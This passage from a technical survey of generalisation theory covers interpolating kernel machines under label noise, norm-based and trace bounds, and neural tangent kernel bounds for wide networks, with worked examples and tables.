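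Zhang and colleagues had already found a hint of this in kernel methods. They solved Kα = y without regularisation on MNIST's 60,000 images of digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. They concluded that a small norm does not predict good generalisation. The comparison is loose because the trace bound uses the norm multiplied by √(tr K), and preprocessing also changes K.

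### Interpolating kernel machines on real data

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, tested whether exact fitting harms prediction. They used the Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), whose sharp peak at x = x′ allows much rougher functions. For each kernel they computed the minimum-norm interpolant directly from α = K⁻¹y. They also trained with an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent and recorded the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Stopping early is a form of regularisation, so if exact fitting did harm, one of the earlier stops should have given a lower test error.

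The table shows test error in per cent on six data sets. The "best stop" columns give the lowest of the five recorded errors. This favours early stopping, because a practitioner could not choose the stop by its test error.

| Data set | Training examples | Gaussian interpolant | Gaussian, best stop | Laplacian interpolant | Laplacian, best stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
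| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 20,000 | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 50,000 | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S (speech in noise) | 20,000 | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 16,000 | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

Early stopping reduced the Laplacian kernel's test error by at most 0.07 percentage points. It reduced the Gaussian kernel's by less than one point on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups, where the reduction was 2.6 points. Fitting the training labels exactly therefore added little to the kernels' error, although that error was sometimes high. On CIFAR-10 they misclassified about half of the images, compared with 14% for the network of Zhang and colleagues.

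### Adding label noise

The classical bounds could still be defended if the labels in these data sets contained almost no noise. Belkin and colleagues therefore built two artificial data sets with known noise and added random labels to real ones.

In the first artificial data set, the inputs have 50 coordinates. The first coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0 for one class and 10 for the other. The remaining 49 are uninformative about the class. The two classes hardly ever overlap, and without added noise the interpolant made almost no errors. Adding 1% label noise increased its norm more than tenfold, but its test error was about 1%, the optimal rate. At 10% noise, its test error was slightly above the optimum.

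The second artificial data set places the class means two standard deviations apart, so even the best possible classifier misclassifies 15.9% of new points. Adding noise barely changed the norm, which was already large, and the interpolant's accuracy stayed within 5% of the optimum. Real data showed the same pattern. Adding 1% noise sharply increased the norm on MNIST, where almost every digit is legible, but even 10% made little difference on TIMIT, where the labels are already uncertain.

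Results on 15,000 MNIST images show how much harm the noise does. Belkin and colleagues randomised 10% of the labels in both the training and test data. A random label among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten, so 9% of the test labels became wrong, and no classifier can predict those. If noise in the training set did no harm, a classifier with a clean error of e would have an error of 9% + 0.9e, which is the value in the third column of the table.

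| Method | Test error, no noise | If training noise did no harm | Test error, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interpolant | 2.07% | 10.9% | 12.16% |
| Laplacian interpolant | 2.39% | 11.2% | 11.41% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 13.1% | 21.21% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.32% | 12.9% | 13.06% |

The Gaussian interpolant lost about 1.3 points by fitting the noisy labels, and the Laplacian interpolant lost about 0.3. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, also fits every training label, but it lost 8 points. So the loss depends on how a method fits the noise. Averaging five neighbours, which no longer fits every label, removes nearly all of the nearest-neighbour loss.

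The experiments used noise levels up to 80%, at which only one label in five is sure to be the original. The interpolants still performed well above chance, and their error stayed close to the optimal error.

These high noise levels leave little room for a useful bound. Belkin's 2021 survey considers a two-class problem in which a share q of the labels is random and the rest are correct. Even the best classifier has an error rate of q/2. An interpolant has no training error, so its generalisation gap is at least q/2, however many examples it is trained on. A useful bound on the gap must lie between q/2 and 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. At q = 0.8 the range is 0.4 to 0.5, so a bound more than 1.25 times the smallest possible gap is useless.

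Sterkenburg and colleagues infer from the same inequality that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for noisy interpolation. This doesn't follow if "vacuous" means a bound of 1 or more. With 5% of labels flipped, the inequality would permit a bound of 6%, which would be very informative. Ruling out the classical kernel bounds requires a further argument about the norm.

### How long it takes to fit noise

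Zhang and colleagues had found that neural networks need only about three times as much training to fit random labels as true ones. Their networks used ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero and so have a kink at zero. Belkin and colleagues counted the epochs that kernel machines need to classify every training example correctly.

| Labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
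| Laplacian, original | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian, random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian, original | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel resembles the ReLU networks in how much longer it takes to fit random labels than true ones. Belkin and colleagues put this slowdown at no more than a factor of two, although it is 2.6 on SVHN. The Gaussian kernel took 44 times as many epochs to fit random labels on MNIST as to fit the true ones. A smooth kernel such as the Gaussian has many tiny eigenvalues, and gradient descent moves slowly along the corresponding eigenvectors. Fitting random labels requires movement in those directions.

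Despite this difference, the two kernels have similar test errors on every data set in the study, with or without added noise. How easily a model can fit random labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts, so Belkin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the structure of the kernel, such as its dependence on distance alone. They guessed that the kinks in the Laplacian kernel and in ReLU units affect training similarly. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) later supported this comparison by proving that, for inputs on a sphere, the Laplacian kernel defines the same set of functions as the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide ReLU networks during training.

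### A theorem about the norm

Belkin and colleagues also proved that label noise forces the norm to grow with n for smooth kernels. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs come from a bounded region of d-dimensional space.
- The label is random, given the input, for a set of inputs with positive probability. Even the best classifier therefore makes errors.
- The function h belongs to the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel, classifies every training example correctly, and has a margin above some fixed t > 0.

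The margin condition rules out functions that have a small norm only because someone has scaled them down. Under these assumptions, with high probability,

‖h‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The result holds for every such function, whatever algorithm or loss produced it.

The proof applies a uniform convergence bound to the ball of functions with norm at most R, using a loss that is zero only when the margin is at least t. Because the labels are noisy, every function has an expected loss above some positive constant. If a function in the ball fits the training data with margin t, its training loss is zero, so its generalisation gap exceeds that constant. The bound must be at least as large as this gap, which requires the ball to have a capacity proportional to n.

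The capacity measure here is the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only patterns the functions can produce with a given margin. Belkin (2018), in *Approximation beats concentration?*, had shown that for smooth kernels this dimension grows only like (log R)^d. Setting (log R)^d proportional to n gives the exponential in the theorem.

The paper's definition requires margin t on only a fixed share of the training points, but the proof sets the training loss to exactly zero, which requires that margin on all of them. The theorem is therefore safest to apply to functions that fit every training point with a margin, as interpolants do.

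Most bounds for kernel methods scale as a power of the norm divided by a power of n. If the norm grows faster than any power of n, these bounds tend to infinity. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues note that these bounds include a fixed accuracy parameter and so do not apply to interpolants.

The theorem is strong in low dimensions but very weak in high ones. With n = 10,000, the quantity n^(1/d) is 100 when d = 2 and about 6.3 when d = 5. When d = 50, as in the artificial data sets, it is only 1.2, compared with 1.1 at n = 100. Doubling it when d = 50 takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many examples.

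The theorem does not specify A and B. If both were 1, then at d = 50 the norm the theorem guarantees would stay below √n for every sample size from 10 to roughly 10¹⁰⁴. A norm that grows more slowly than √n does not undermine the trace bound, because the bound's norm term then shrinks. So for the 50-dimensional data, and even more for the 784-pixel MNIST images, the argument against the bounds rests largely on the norms that Belkin and colleagues measured. These norms grew quickly with n, and the reported values are probably too low, because solving the nearly singular system Kα = y loses numerical precision.

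### A noise floor for the trace bound

A short calculation gives a stronger result for the trace bound in high dimensions. It requires no assumptions about the kernel's smoothness or the input dimension.

Suppose each label is ±1 and noise flips it independently with probability p. Given the input, the label then has an average of +(1 − 2p) or −(1 − 2p) and a variance of 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p). Let m be the vector of the n averages, so that y = m + e, where e is pure noise with mean zero. We hold the inputs fixed, assume that K is invertible, and average over the noise. The cross terms between m and e vanish, and the squared terms in e pick out the diagonal of K⁻¹:

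E[yᵀK⁻¹y] = mᵀK⁻¹m + 4p(1 − p) tr K⁻¹ ≥ 4p(1 − p) tr K⁻¹.

The trace of K is the sum of its eigenvalues λᵢ, and the trace of K⁻¹ is the sum of their reciprocals. Since √λᵢ × 1/√λᵢ = 1 for each i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

n² = ( Σᵢ √λᵢ · 1/√λᵢ )² ≤ tr K · tr K⁻¹.

Multiplying the first inequality by tr K and applying the second gives

E[yᵀK⁻¹y] · tr K ≥ 4p(1 − p) n².

For the interpolant with γ = 1, the norm term in the margin bound is 2√(yᵀK⁻¹y · tr K)/n. The average of its square is therefore at least 16p(1 − p), which corresponds to a norm term of

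4√( p(1 − p) ).

This floor does not depend on the kernel or on n, so a better kernel or more data cannot remove it. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the squared norm of the interpolant therefore grows at least in proportion to n, and this growth cancels the 1/√n in the trace bound.

The floor reaches 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, when p is 1.6%, and it reaches 1 when p is about 6.7%. From 6.7% upwards, the norm term alone makes the bound vacuous. Below 1.6% the bound can still be informative, but it is far from tight. With 1% of labels flipped, the floor is 0.40, whereas a classifier that predicts optimally has a generalisation gap of 0.01. For small p, the floor grows roughly in proportion to the square root of p, while the optimal error grows in proportion to p.

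Stopping training as soon as every prediction has the same sign as its label does not avoid the floor. Suppose a function f has a margin of at least γ on every training point. In the sum Σᵢ eᵢ f(xᵢ), an unflipped label contributes 2p|f(xᵢ)| and a flipped one contributes 2(1 − p)|f(xᵢ)|, so the sum is at least about 4p(1 − p)γn. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the trace bound, the sum is at most ‖f‖√(eᵀKe), and the average of eᵀKe is 4p(1 − p) tr K. The norm term for a general margin, 2‖f‖√(tr K)/(γn), is therefore again at least about 4√(p(1 − p)) on average.

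### What the interpolant predicts in the two-cluster example

In the two-cluster example with 25 labels flipped in each cluster, the norm term for the interpolant is 1.95, compared with a floor of 0.87 for 5% noise. The interpolant still predicts new points as well as possible.

Suppose a new point has similarity 0.8 with all 500 training points in its own cluster and 0 with the others. The prediction is then 0.8 times the sum of the weights αᵢ in that cluster. For the positive cluster, adding up the equations Kα = y gives the row sum, 400.2, times the sum of the weights on the left, and the sum of the labels, 450, on the right. The weights therefore sum to 450/400.2 = 1.124, and the prediction is 0.8 × 1.124, or about 0.90. In the negative cluster it is about −0.90.

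Every new point therefore gets the majority label of its cluster. If noise also flips 5% of new labels, the interpolant gets only those 5% wrong, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. The spikes at the 50 mislabelled training points do not affect predictions elsewhere.

The same calculation works for other noise levels. The floor column gives the lowest norm term any kernel could have at each level.

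| Labels flipped | Prediction on a new point | Error rate on new data | Floor | Norm term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±1.00 | 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1% | ±0.98 | 1% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5% | ±0.90 | 5% | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 10% | ±0.80 | 10% | 1.20 | 2.68 |
| 40% | ±0.20 | 40% | 1.96 | 4.38 |

Flipping 1% of the labels multiplies the norm by nine, close to the tenfold increase that Belkin and colleagues saw on their separable data set. The last row corresponds to their 80% noise level, because half of the randomised labels in a two-class problem are correct by chance.

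The very unequal eigenvalues of the kernel matrix make the kernel useful, but they also push the norm term above the floor. At 5% noise, lowering the similarity within clusters from 0.8 to about 0.08 would reduce the norm term to 0.95, the lowest value that any within-cluster similarity gives. Predictions would fall from 0.90 to 0.88, and the error rate would not change. Adding the confidence term of 0.13 would still put the bound above 1.

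The example favours interpolation because no new point lies especially close to a flipped training point. In real data some do, and the spike at the flipped point can then affect their predictions. Belkin uses a function that interpolates linearly between the corners of a triangle, or of its d-dimensional equivalent, to explain why this matters less in high dimensions. If one corner has a wrong label and all the others are right, the function predicts wrongly on 1/2^d of the volume. This is a quarter of the area of a triangle, but less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the volume in 50 dimensions.

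Whether fitting noise does harm also depends on how one measures error. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that the minimum-norm interpolant never converges to the true function in certain norms slightly stronger than the usual average squared error. These norms also penalise roughness, so they give narrow spikes more weight.

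## Wide neural networks as kernel machines: the bound of Arora and co-authors, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a very wide neural network, one with many units in each hidden layer, behaves like a kernel method when trained by gradient descent. Its kernel is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In 2019 Arora and colleagues used the same idea to prove a generalisation bound for two-layer networks. The bound's main term depends on the supervision complexity of the labels, yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is computed from the network's kernel.

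### The neural tangent kernel

Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on the input x, and let θ₀ be the random weights it starts with. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ⟨∇f(θ₀, x), θ − θ₀⟩.

The gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how fast the output at x changes as each weight changes. It stays fixed during training, so the right-hand side is linear in θ, although it is still a complicated function of x. The NTK is the inner product of two such gradients,

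k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(θ₀, x), ∇f(θ₀, x′)⟩.

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the weight changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other.

Suppose that the network's initial output is zero everywhere. One way to arrange this, which Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, describe, is to use the difference between two copies of a network with identical starting weights. With a squared loss, every step of gradient descent then changes the weights by a weighted sum of the n training gradients. After any number of steps, the total change is Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(θ₀, xᵢ) for some coefficients αᵢ, and the linearised network computes

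f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

This is a kernel predictor. Once it fits all the targets, its coefficients must be α = K⁻¹y, so it is the minimum-norm interpolant. Its RKHS norm is the distance the weights have moved from their initial values θ₀, so ‖θ − θ₀‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Width keeps the weights close to where they started. Suppose the output is 1/√m times the sum of the contributions of m hidden units. If each unit's contribution changes by 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. So in a wider network each unit needs to move less, which improves the linear approximation, while the total distance over all units stays the same. This regime is called lazy training.

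### The two-layer network and its kernel matrix

Arora and colleagues studied the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣᵀx),

which has m ReLU units. Each output weight aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random and never changes. Gradient descent trains only the input weights wᵣ, which start as Gaussian random numbers with a small standard deviation κ, so the initial output is close to zero. The inputs have length 1, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the training objective is half the sum of the squared errors.

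The kernel of this network has a closed form. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if the unit is active on x, meaning that wᵣᵀx ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is therefore xᵀx′ times the share of units that are active on both. In a very wide network this share approaches the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of both inputs, which is 1/2 for identical inputs and falls in proportion to the angle between them. The limit of the kernel matrix is

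H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀxⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢᵀxⱼ)) / 2π.

An input has similarity 1/2 with itself, 1/6 with an input 60 degrees away and 0 with an input at right angles to it. The matrix is invertible if no two training inputs are parallel.

The two-cluster example is a special case of this kernel. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, one can place 500 points in each cluster so that any two points in the same cluster are about 23 degrees apart and points in different clusters are at right angles. The entries of H∞ are then 0.5 on the diagonal, 0.4 within clusters and 0 between them, so H∞ is half the matrix K of the first section. H∞ has two eigenvalues of 200.1 and 998 of 0.1.

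### How fast the network learns each part of the labels

Let u(k) be the vector of the network's predictions on the training inputs after k steps of size η. If the kernel matrix stayed equal to H∞, each step would change the predictions by −ηH∞(u(k) − y). Starting from zero, the remaining error would be

y − u(k) = (I − ηH∞)ᵏ y.

Along the eigenvector vᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ at every step, independently of the other directions. Arora and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network follows this path to within any chosen accuracy ε:

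‖y − u(k)‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢᵀy)² ) ± ε.

Most of the proof shows that the network's actual kernel matrix hardly changes during training. Simon Du and colleagues had already shown that each unit's weight vector moves by at most 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ₀) over the whole of training, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H∞. The kernel matrix changes only when a unit switches between active and inactive on some training input. A unit can do so only if wᵣᵀx started within that distance of zero, and the share of such units shrinks like 1/√m. The initial matrix is close to H∞ by Hoeffding's inequality, because each of its entries is an average over m independent units. The remaining discrepancies add up over the training steps, but their sum stays bounded because each is proportional to the current error, which shrinks geometrically.

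The formula explains why random labels take longer to fit than true ones, as Zhang and colleagues observed in 2016. In the two-cluster example, the eigenvalue for directions that distinguish the clusters is 2,001 times as large as the eigenvalue for directions that distinguish points within a cluster. With η = 0.0002, the network learns 99% of the cluster component of the labels in 113 steps but needs about 230,000 to learn 99% of the rest. Clean labels have only the cluster component, whereas random labels lie almost wholly in the within-cluster directions, which the network learns slowly.

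Labels with 25 flips per cluster have both components, so training has two phases. The table follows a point in the positive cluster that is wrongly labelled −1.

| Steps | Prediction at the mislabelled point | Distance the weights have moved, D | √(2D²/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | +0.89 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | +0.86 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 32,000 | 0.00 | 20.7 | 0.93 |
| 230,000 | −0.98 | 43.2 | 1.93 |

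For its first 32,000 steps, the network predicts the mislabelled point's correct label rather than its training label. The last column shows the main term of the generalisation bound, which rises from 0.09 to 1.93 while the network's predictions on new points barely change. A new point in the cluster gets a prediction of about +0.9 in every row.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar 2019 theorem for two-layer networks and clustered data. It shows that gradient descent fits the correct labels before it begins to fit the wrong ones, but it applies only to the training data.

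### How far the weights move

The next step of the proof turns the path of the errors into a distance. Let Z be the matrix whose n columns are the gradients at the training inputs, so that ZᵀZ = H, the kernel matrix at initialisation. Step k of the linearised network moves the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)ᵏy. The sum of η(I − ηH)ᵏ over all k is a geometric series equal to H⁻¹, so the total movement is ZH⁻¹y, and its squared length is

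yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

Arora and colleagues proved that the distance for the real network is at most √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) plus two error terms. The first is proportional to κ, the scale of the initial weights, and the second shrinks as m^(−1/4), where m is the width.

In the two-cluster example with clean labels, adding up the earlier per-unit limits over all m units allows a total movement of up to 40,000, and the new formula gives a limit of 2.2. The older limit depends only on the smallest eigenvalue, while the new one depends on the directions in which the labels lie.

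The same quantity can assess single training examples. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) scores each example by how much removing it lowers yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. In the two-cluster example with flipped labels, removing a mislabelled point lowers the value by 36, while removing a correctly labelled one lowers it by 0.1. The score therefore identifies all 50 wrong labels before any network is trained.

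Hu and colleagues used the link between distance and norm differently, adding a penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training objective to discourage the weights from moving. They proved that training a wide network then gives kernel ridge regression, with coefficients α = (K + μI)⁻¹y in place of K⁻¹y. Their bound on this method's error on correctly labelled new data is comparable to the bound one can get by training on clean labels.

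The two-cluster example shows why. With 25 flipped labels per cluster and μ = 5, the weights move 2.1 instead of 43.6, which is less than when the network fits the clean labels exactly. The prediction at a mislabelled point is 0.84 with the correct sign, so the network classifies the point correctly despite its wrong label. Predictions on new points drop only from 0.90 to 0.88. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the penalty matched or beat early stopping, and accuracy on held-out data rose almost steadily throughout training.

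### From distance to a generalisation bound

The remaining step is to bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks whose weights lie within distance B of their starting point. Arora and colleagues also required each unit's weights to lie within a small distance R of their starting point, which the per-unit bound guarantees. Few units can then switch between active and inactive on any given training input, so replacing every network in the class with its linearised version changes the complexity only slightly.

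The linearised class is a ball in the RKHS of the network's kernel, so the trace bound applies. Each diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, its trace is n/2, and the complexity is at most

B√(n/2)/n = B/√(2n),

plus small terms that vanish as the width grows. The ball has its centre at the initial network and not at the zero function, which does not affect its complexity.

The distance the weights actually moved depends on the sample, so the proof uses a grid of budgets: 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to about √(n/λ₀). The result holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero for an exact prediction and changes no faster than the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the initial weights, the expected loss of the trained network is at most

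√( 2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n ) + O( √( ln(n/(λ₀δ)) / n ) ).

For labels of ±1, the margin loss with γ = 1 meets these conditions, so the same expression bounds the error rate on new data.

Because the trace of H∞ is n/2, the first term equals 2√(yᵀK⁻¹y · tr K)/n with K = H∞. This is the norm term that the margin theorem of 2002 already gives for the minimum-norm interpolant at γ = 1. Halving the kernel matrix does not change this expression, so the values for the two-cluster example are the same as before, from 0.10 for the clean labels to 4.47 for the random ones. Arora and colleagues added a proof that the formula applies to a neural network trained by gradient descent, with a kernel that follows from the architecture.

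With the constants from the proof, δ = 0.05 and 100 budgets, the second term is about 0.36 when n = 1,000. The bound then guarantees an error rate below about 0.46 for the clean labels, slightly better than a coin toss, although the network makes no mistakes on this problem.

Even so, the theorem had properties that earlier bounds for neural networks lacked. The width m does not appear in it, so adding units doesn't weaken the guarantee once the network is wide enough. Most bounds based on the norms of the weights grow with the width, according to the survey *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), although test error usually does not. The quantity also depends only on the training set, so anyone can compute it before training a network. Earlier bounds with values below 1, such as Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy's 2017 bounds for MNIST, require a trained network. The labels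 also enter the formula directly, so its value can differ between true and random labels on the same images.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR

Arora and colleagues tested both parts of the theory on the first two classes of MNIST (zeros and ones) and of CIFAR (aeroplanes and cars). Each task had 10,000 training images, scaled to length 1, and 2,000 validation images. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden units, κ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001 until the loss stopped improving.

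The first experiment compared training speeds for true labels, random labels and worst-case labels, where the label vector was the eigenvector of H∞ with the smallest eigenvalue. As the formula predicted, the network trained fastest on true labels, more slowly on random labels, which spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, and extremely slowly on the worst-case labels.

In the second experiment, they replaced a share of the labels in both the training and test data with random ones and trained until convergence. The main term of the bound, computed from the data alone, rose with the share of random labels. Its trend almost matched that of the test loss and followed the classification error.

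The bound follows the trend of the test error but not its level. Arora and colleagues plotted the values but did not tabulate them, but the noise floor from the previous section applies to every data set scaled in this way. It puts the main term above 1, on average, once random labels make up more than about 13% of the data, and at 2 or more when all labels are random. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) shows that yᵀK⁻¹y is close to its mean with high probability when the labels are random, so a single draw of labels gives nearly the same result. With half of the labels random, no classifier can get below a 25% error rate, and the main term is about 1.7 or more. The bound is therefore vacuous over most of the range in which it follows the test error. For the true labels of these two tasks, the floor is close to zero and does not rule out a value below 1.

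A measure that follows the test error can be useful even if it fails as a guarantee, for example for ranking data sets by difficulty. But the experiment varied only the amount of label noise, and almost any measure that increases when labels become harder to fit would pass that test. A more demanding test would vary the number of training examples and check whether the computed value falls as fast as the error. According to the 2020 survey, no known study had done this for bounds based on the NTK.

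### Functions that wide networks can learn

The bound also shows which target functions a wide network can learn from a moderate number of examples. If yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y stays below a constant M for any number of examples n, the main term is at most √(2M/n), which goes to zero as n grows.

For a linear target y = βᵀx, where β has length 1, Arora and colleagues state that √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) is at most 3. The main term is then at most √(18/n), which falls to 0.1 at 1,800 examples. Their proof gives 2 in place of 3. Expanding the arccosine as a power series shows that H∞ equals one quarter of XᵀX, the matrix of inner products of the inputs, plus matrices without negative eigenvalues. Adding such matrices cannot increase yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y, and with XᵀX/4 alone the value is at most 4. The main term is therefore at most √(8/n), which falls to 0.1 at 800 examples.

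Neither number depends on the input dimension d, but the targets shrink as d grows if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere. The average absolute value of βᵀx is then about √(2/(πd)), which is below 0.1 when d is 64 or more, so a network that always outputs zero already has an average absolute error below 0.1. The guarantee is informative in high dimensions only if the inputs vary mostly along β.

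Similar bounds hold for even powers of βᵀx, and sums of learnable functions are also learnable. This includes cosines, which are sums of even powers. For the target (cos(βᵀx) − 1)/2, the theorem gives a main term of 0.1 with about 620 examples when β has length 1. When β has length 5, so that the cosine oscillates five times as fast, the same main term requires about 62 million. Fewer examples may be enough to learn these functions, but the guarantee deteriorates steeply for rough functions.

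The power series for H∞ contains the first power of xᵢᵀxⱼ and all even powers, but no cubes or higher odd powers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a target such as (βᵀx)³. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, had proved a result without this restriction, showing that wide networks with two or three layers can learn smaller networks with smooth activation functions from a number of examples that hardly depends on the width. Their theorem requires more smoothness, though, and excludes the function z·arctan(z/2) applied to βᵀx, which Arora and colleagues cover.

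A practitioner can compute yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y from the data alone, whereas the guarantee from Allen-Zhu and colleagues is relative to the best small network for the task, which nobody knows for a real data set. Their three-layer result, however, goes beyond the linear approximation, so its scope is wider than that of a kernel method.

### Deeper networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extended the bound to ReLU networks with any number of layers L. They train the network with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, taking one step per example, and choose the final network at random from the n networks produced during training.

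Unlike the proof of Arora and colleagues, this one never follows the network to exact interpolation. Near its random starting point, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the training loss is almost convex, and standard results on convex optimisation bound the total loss over the pass. Each example is new to the network when it arrives, so the average of these losses estimates the loss on new data. The first part of the resulting bound is four times the training loss of the best function in the linearised class within a radius R, and the second is of order LR/√n. Increasing R reduces the first part and increases the second.

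If the radius is just large enough to fit the labels, the bound becomes L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where L is the depth and Θ is the NTK matrix of the whole network. The factor of L weakens the guarantee as layers are added, whereas practitioners often find that deeper networks predict better.

The 2020 survey describes the Cao–Gu bound as non-vacuous, at least in its main term, with values close to 1 on MNIST when more than 20% of the labels are corrupted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main term omits an unspecified constant and depends on the scale of the kernel. Multiplying Θ by 4 halves √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) without changing the kernel method's predictions. A value below 1 is a guarantee only if it includes the constant for that scale.

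### How wide the network must be

All these theorems require enormous widths. Arora and colleagues' result on training speed requires a width m of at least a constant times n⁷/(λ₀⁴κ²δ⁴ε²). In the two-cluster example, n⁷/λ₀⁴ alone is 10²⁵, and dividing by κ²δ⁴ε² makes the requirement larger still. The width that Cao and Gu require also grows like n⁷. Because the theorems leave their constants unspecified, it was long unclear how many units they would require in a concrete case.

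Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, supplied such numbers, along with a proof fully checked by the Lean software. The theorem covers a related two-layer network in which both layers are trained and the activation function is smooth, such as tanh, instead of ReLU. It assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix is at least λ₀ > 0. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared training error after time t is at most ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2). Time is continuous here, which corresponds to gradient descent with very small steps. The theorem does not bound the error on new data.

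The proof requires the network to be wide enough that the random initial kernel matrix is close to its infinite-width limit, and wide enough that the matrix stays close to its initial value during training. The second condition is far harder to meet. Zhu calculated the width each condition requires for random inputs with δ = 0.01.

| Training points | Input dimension | Units needed for the initial matrix | Units needed for the whole proof |
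|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 180 to 270 million | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 390 to 900 million | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

A network with 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units and 8 inputs uses more than 20 quadrillion weights to fit 16 numbers. With Zhu's constants, tanh and ±1 labels, the second condition requires the width to exceed (672n²/λ₀²)². For 1,000 training points, that threshold would be about 7 × 10²² even if λ₀ stayed at 0.05, and λ₀ generally shrinks as points are added.

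Formal checking also made some hidden steps explicit. The kernel stays stable only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if the error decays, which in turn depends on a stable kernel. Informal proofs deal with this circularity in a sentence or two. Zhu considers the first moment at which the kernel could leave its allowed range and shows that no such moment exists. An earlier version of the work assumed the bound on how far the weights move, and the final version proves it.

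The work in Lean also showed that the first condition requires more width than necessary. The standard argument bounds the randomness of each unit's contribution by its worst case. At one accuracy level, using the actual variance instead reduces the estimated width from about 400,000 units to about 9,000 for 16 points, and from 1.7 million to about 17,000 for 32 points. These reductions affect only the initial matrix, and Zhu has not yet built them into the full theorem, so the figures in the table still apply.

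The proof needs these widths, but the approximation can be good enough at much smaller ones. Arora and colleagues observed the predicted order of training speeds on 10,000 images with 10,000 units, far fewer than their theorem requires. One reason narrower networks can suffice is that the proofs require the error in the kernel matrix to be small compared with its smallest eigenvalue, whatever the labels are. In the two-cluster example, an error of 0.1 could reduce the eigenvalues of 0.1 to zero, but it would change the eigenvalues of 200.1 by only 0.05%. Clean labels lie entirely along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so a network much too narrow for the theorem would still learn them at almost the predicted rate. Fitting wrong labels depends on the small eigenvalues, so predictions about it are much more sensitive to errors in the kernel matrix.

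A wide network that follows its kernel closely may also be a poor model of the networks people use. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, reached 96% accuracy and an infinitely wide network described by its NTK reached 77%. The kernels of practical networks change during training, so these networks are not in the lazy regime, and a bound computed from the initial kernel describes a weaker predictor than the one training produces.

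## The dispute over uniform convergence, 2019 to 2021

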